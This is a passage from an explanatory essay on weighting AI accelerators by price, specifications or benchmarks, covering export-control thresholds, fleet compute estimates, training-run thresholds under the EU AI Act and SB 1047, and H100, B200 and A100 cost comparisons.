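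The billing scheme from McDougall and colleagues has the same difficulty. Its equal shares for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and traffic between chips are a choice, and they admit that "there is no weight-free price over a vector", meaning that someone has to decide how much each resource counts. The scheme also makes a resource very expensive if the average customer rarely uses it, so a weight fitted to one mix of customers can be badly wrong for another. On a server that normally costs $8.00 an hour, an hour of full use of a resource costs $8.00 if its average utilization is 25% and $40.00 if it is 5%, before the scheme caps the total bill at $12.00.

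A fitted formula still has advantages over raw prices. It gives the same answer in every country, works for chips that nobody rents out and can't become circular once its exponents are fixed. It should be fitted to prices from before any new control, including prices for chips with an unusual balance of speed and memory if clean ones exist. The January export rule already requires exporters to report memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, so the data for a longer formula would be available.

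### The better weight for each purpose

Specifications are the better choice for a legal threshold on chip exports, because exporters need to know in advance whether a sale is legal and courts need a number that doesn't change from week to week. Separate limits on speed and bandwidth, as in the January rule, are also safer than a single formula, because a chip that exceeds the bandwidth limit can't pass by being slow. The rule's volume limit needs no weights, since officials only have to count units. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

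New chip designs could change this choice. Groq's first chip keeps its data in on-chip memory, which it can read at about 80 TB per second. It generates text very quickly, but its DRAM bandwidth is zero because it has no external DRAM, and its TPP is only about 6,000. If such chips become common, regulators will need a limit on all memory bandwidth or a test of measured throughput. They could also watch rental prices, because if a legal chip starts to rent for several times what its specifications suggest, the formula is probably missing something.

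Peak speed is the better default weight for estimating a country's or company's total compute. Large fleets contain TPUs, Huawei chips and other hardware without a usable market price, so price weights can't produce a total for them. Calculating a second total from memory bandwidth would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of specification. Price weights are better if the question is what the fleet could earn, if most of its chips have an active rental market, or if its owner uses them for a mixture of work that outsiders can't observe. If a fleet is known to do one kind of work, a benchmark of that work is better than either price or peak speed.

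A threshold on a training run doesn't need a chip weight at all, because one can count the operations directly:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Here utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The European Union's AI Act sets 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. At 40% utilization, an H100 takes about 7 million hours to perform that many operations.

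SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train at average cloud prices. At the October 2025 midpoint for one-year H100 contracts, $1.70 an hour, $100 million bought about 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At the March 2026 midpoint of $2.35, it bought 6.1 × 10²⁵. Because a shortage raised prices, a threshold based on cost alone would have fallen by 28% in five months, measured in operations.

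Better algorithms are the main reason to revise a threshold on operations. Research cited by Pilz and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a model just under the threshold could do after three years what originally took 16 times as much computation. If the law's aim is to catch dangerous abilities, testing the finished model may be more useful than counting operations. A limit on cost makes more sense if the aim is to spare small companies from paperwork.

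A benchmark of the buyer's own work is a better weight for comparing costs. A price weight is useless here because it gives every chip the same cost per H100-equivalent. At Silicon Data's prices, a B200 costs $6.94 an hour, 2.24 times the H100's $3.10, so it counts as 2.24 H100s and each H100-equivalent again costs $3.10 an hour.

Using the measured results, a B200 costs $6.94 ÷ 3.2 = $2.17 per H100-equivalent when it generates short texts, which is 30% cheaper than an H100. When it trains, it costs $6.94 ÷ 2.2 = $3.15, slightly more than an H100. If training speed is proportional to peak speed, an A100 at $1.64 costs $5.20 per H100-equivalent and is a bad choice for training, though it may still suit a small model that needs little computation.

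A buyer who can't run a trial should use a published benchmark with a model and text length similar to their own. Peak speed per dollar is an acceptable substitute for a benchmark when comparing chips for training. It is also acceptable for measuring long-term trends, because few benchmarks cover chips made 10 or 20 years apart. Pilz and colleagues report that accelerators' peak speed per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.
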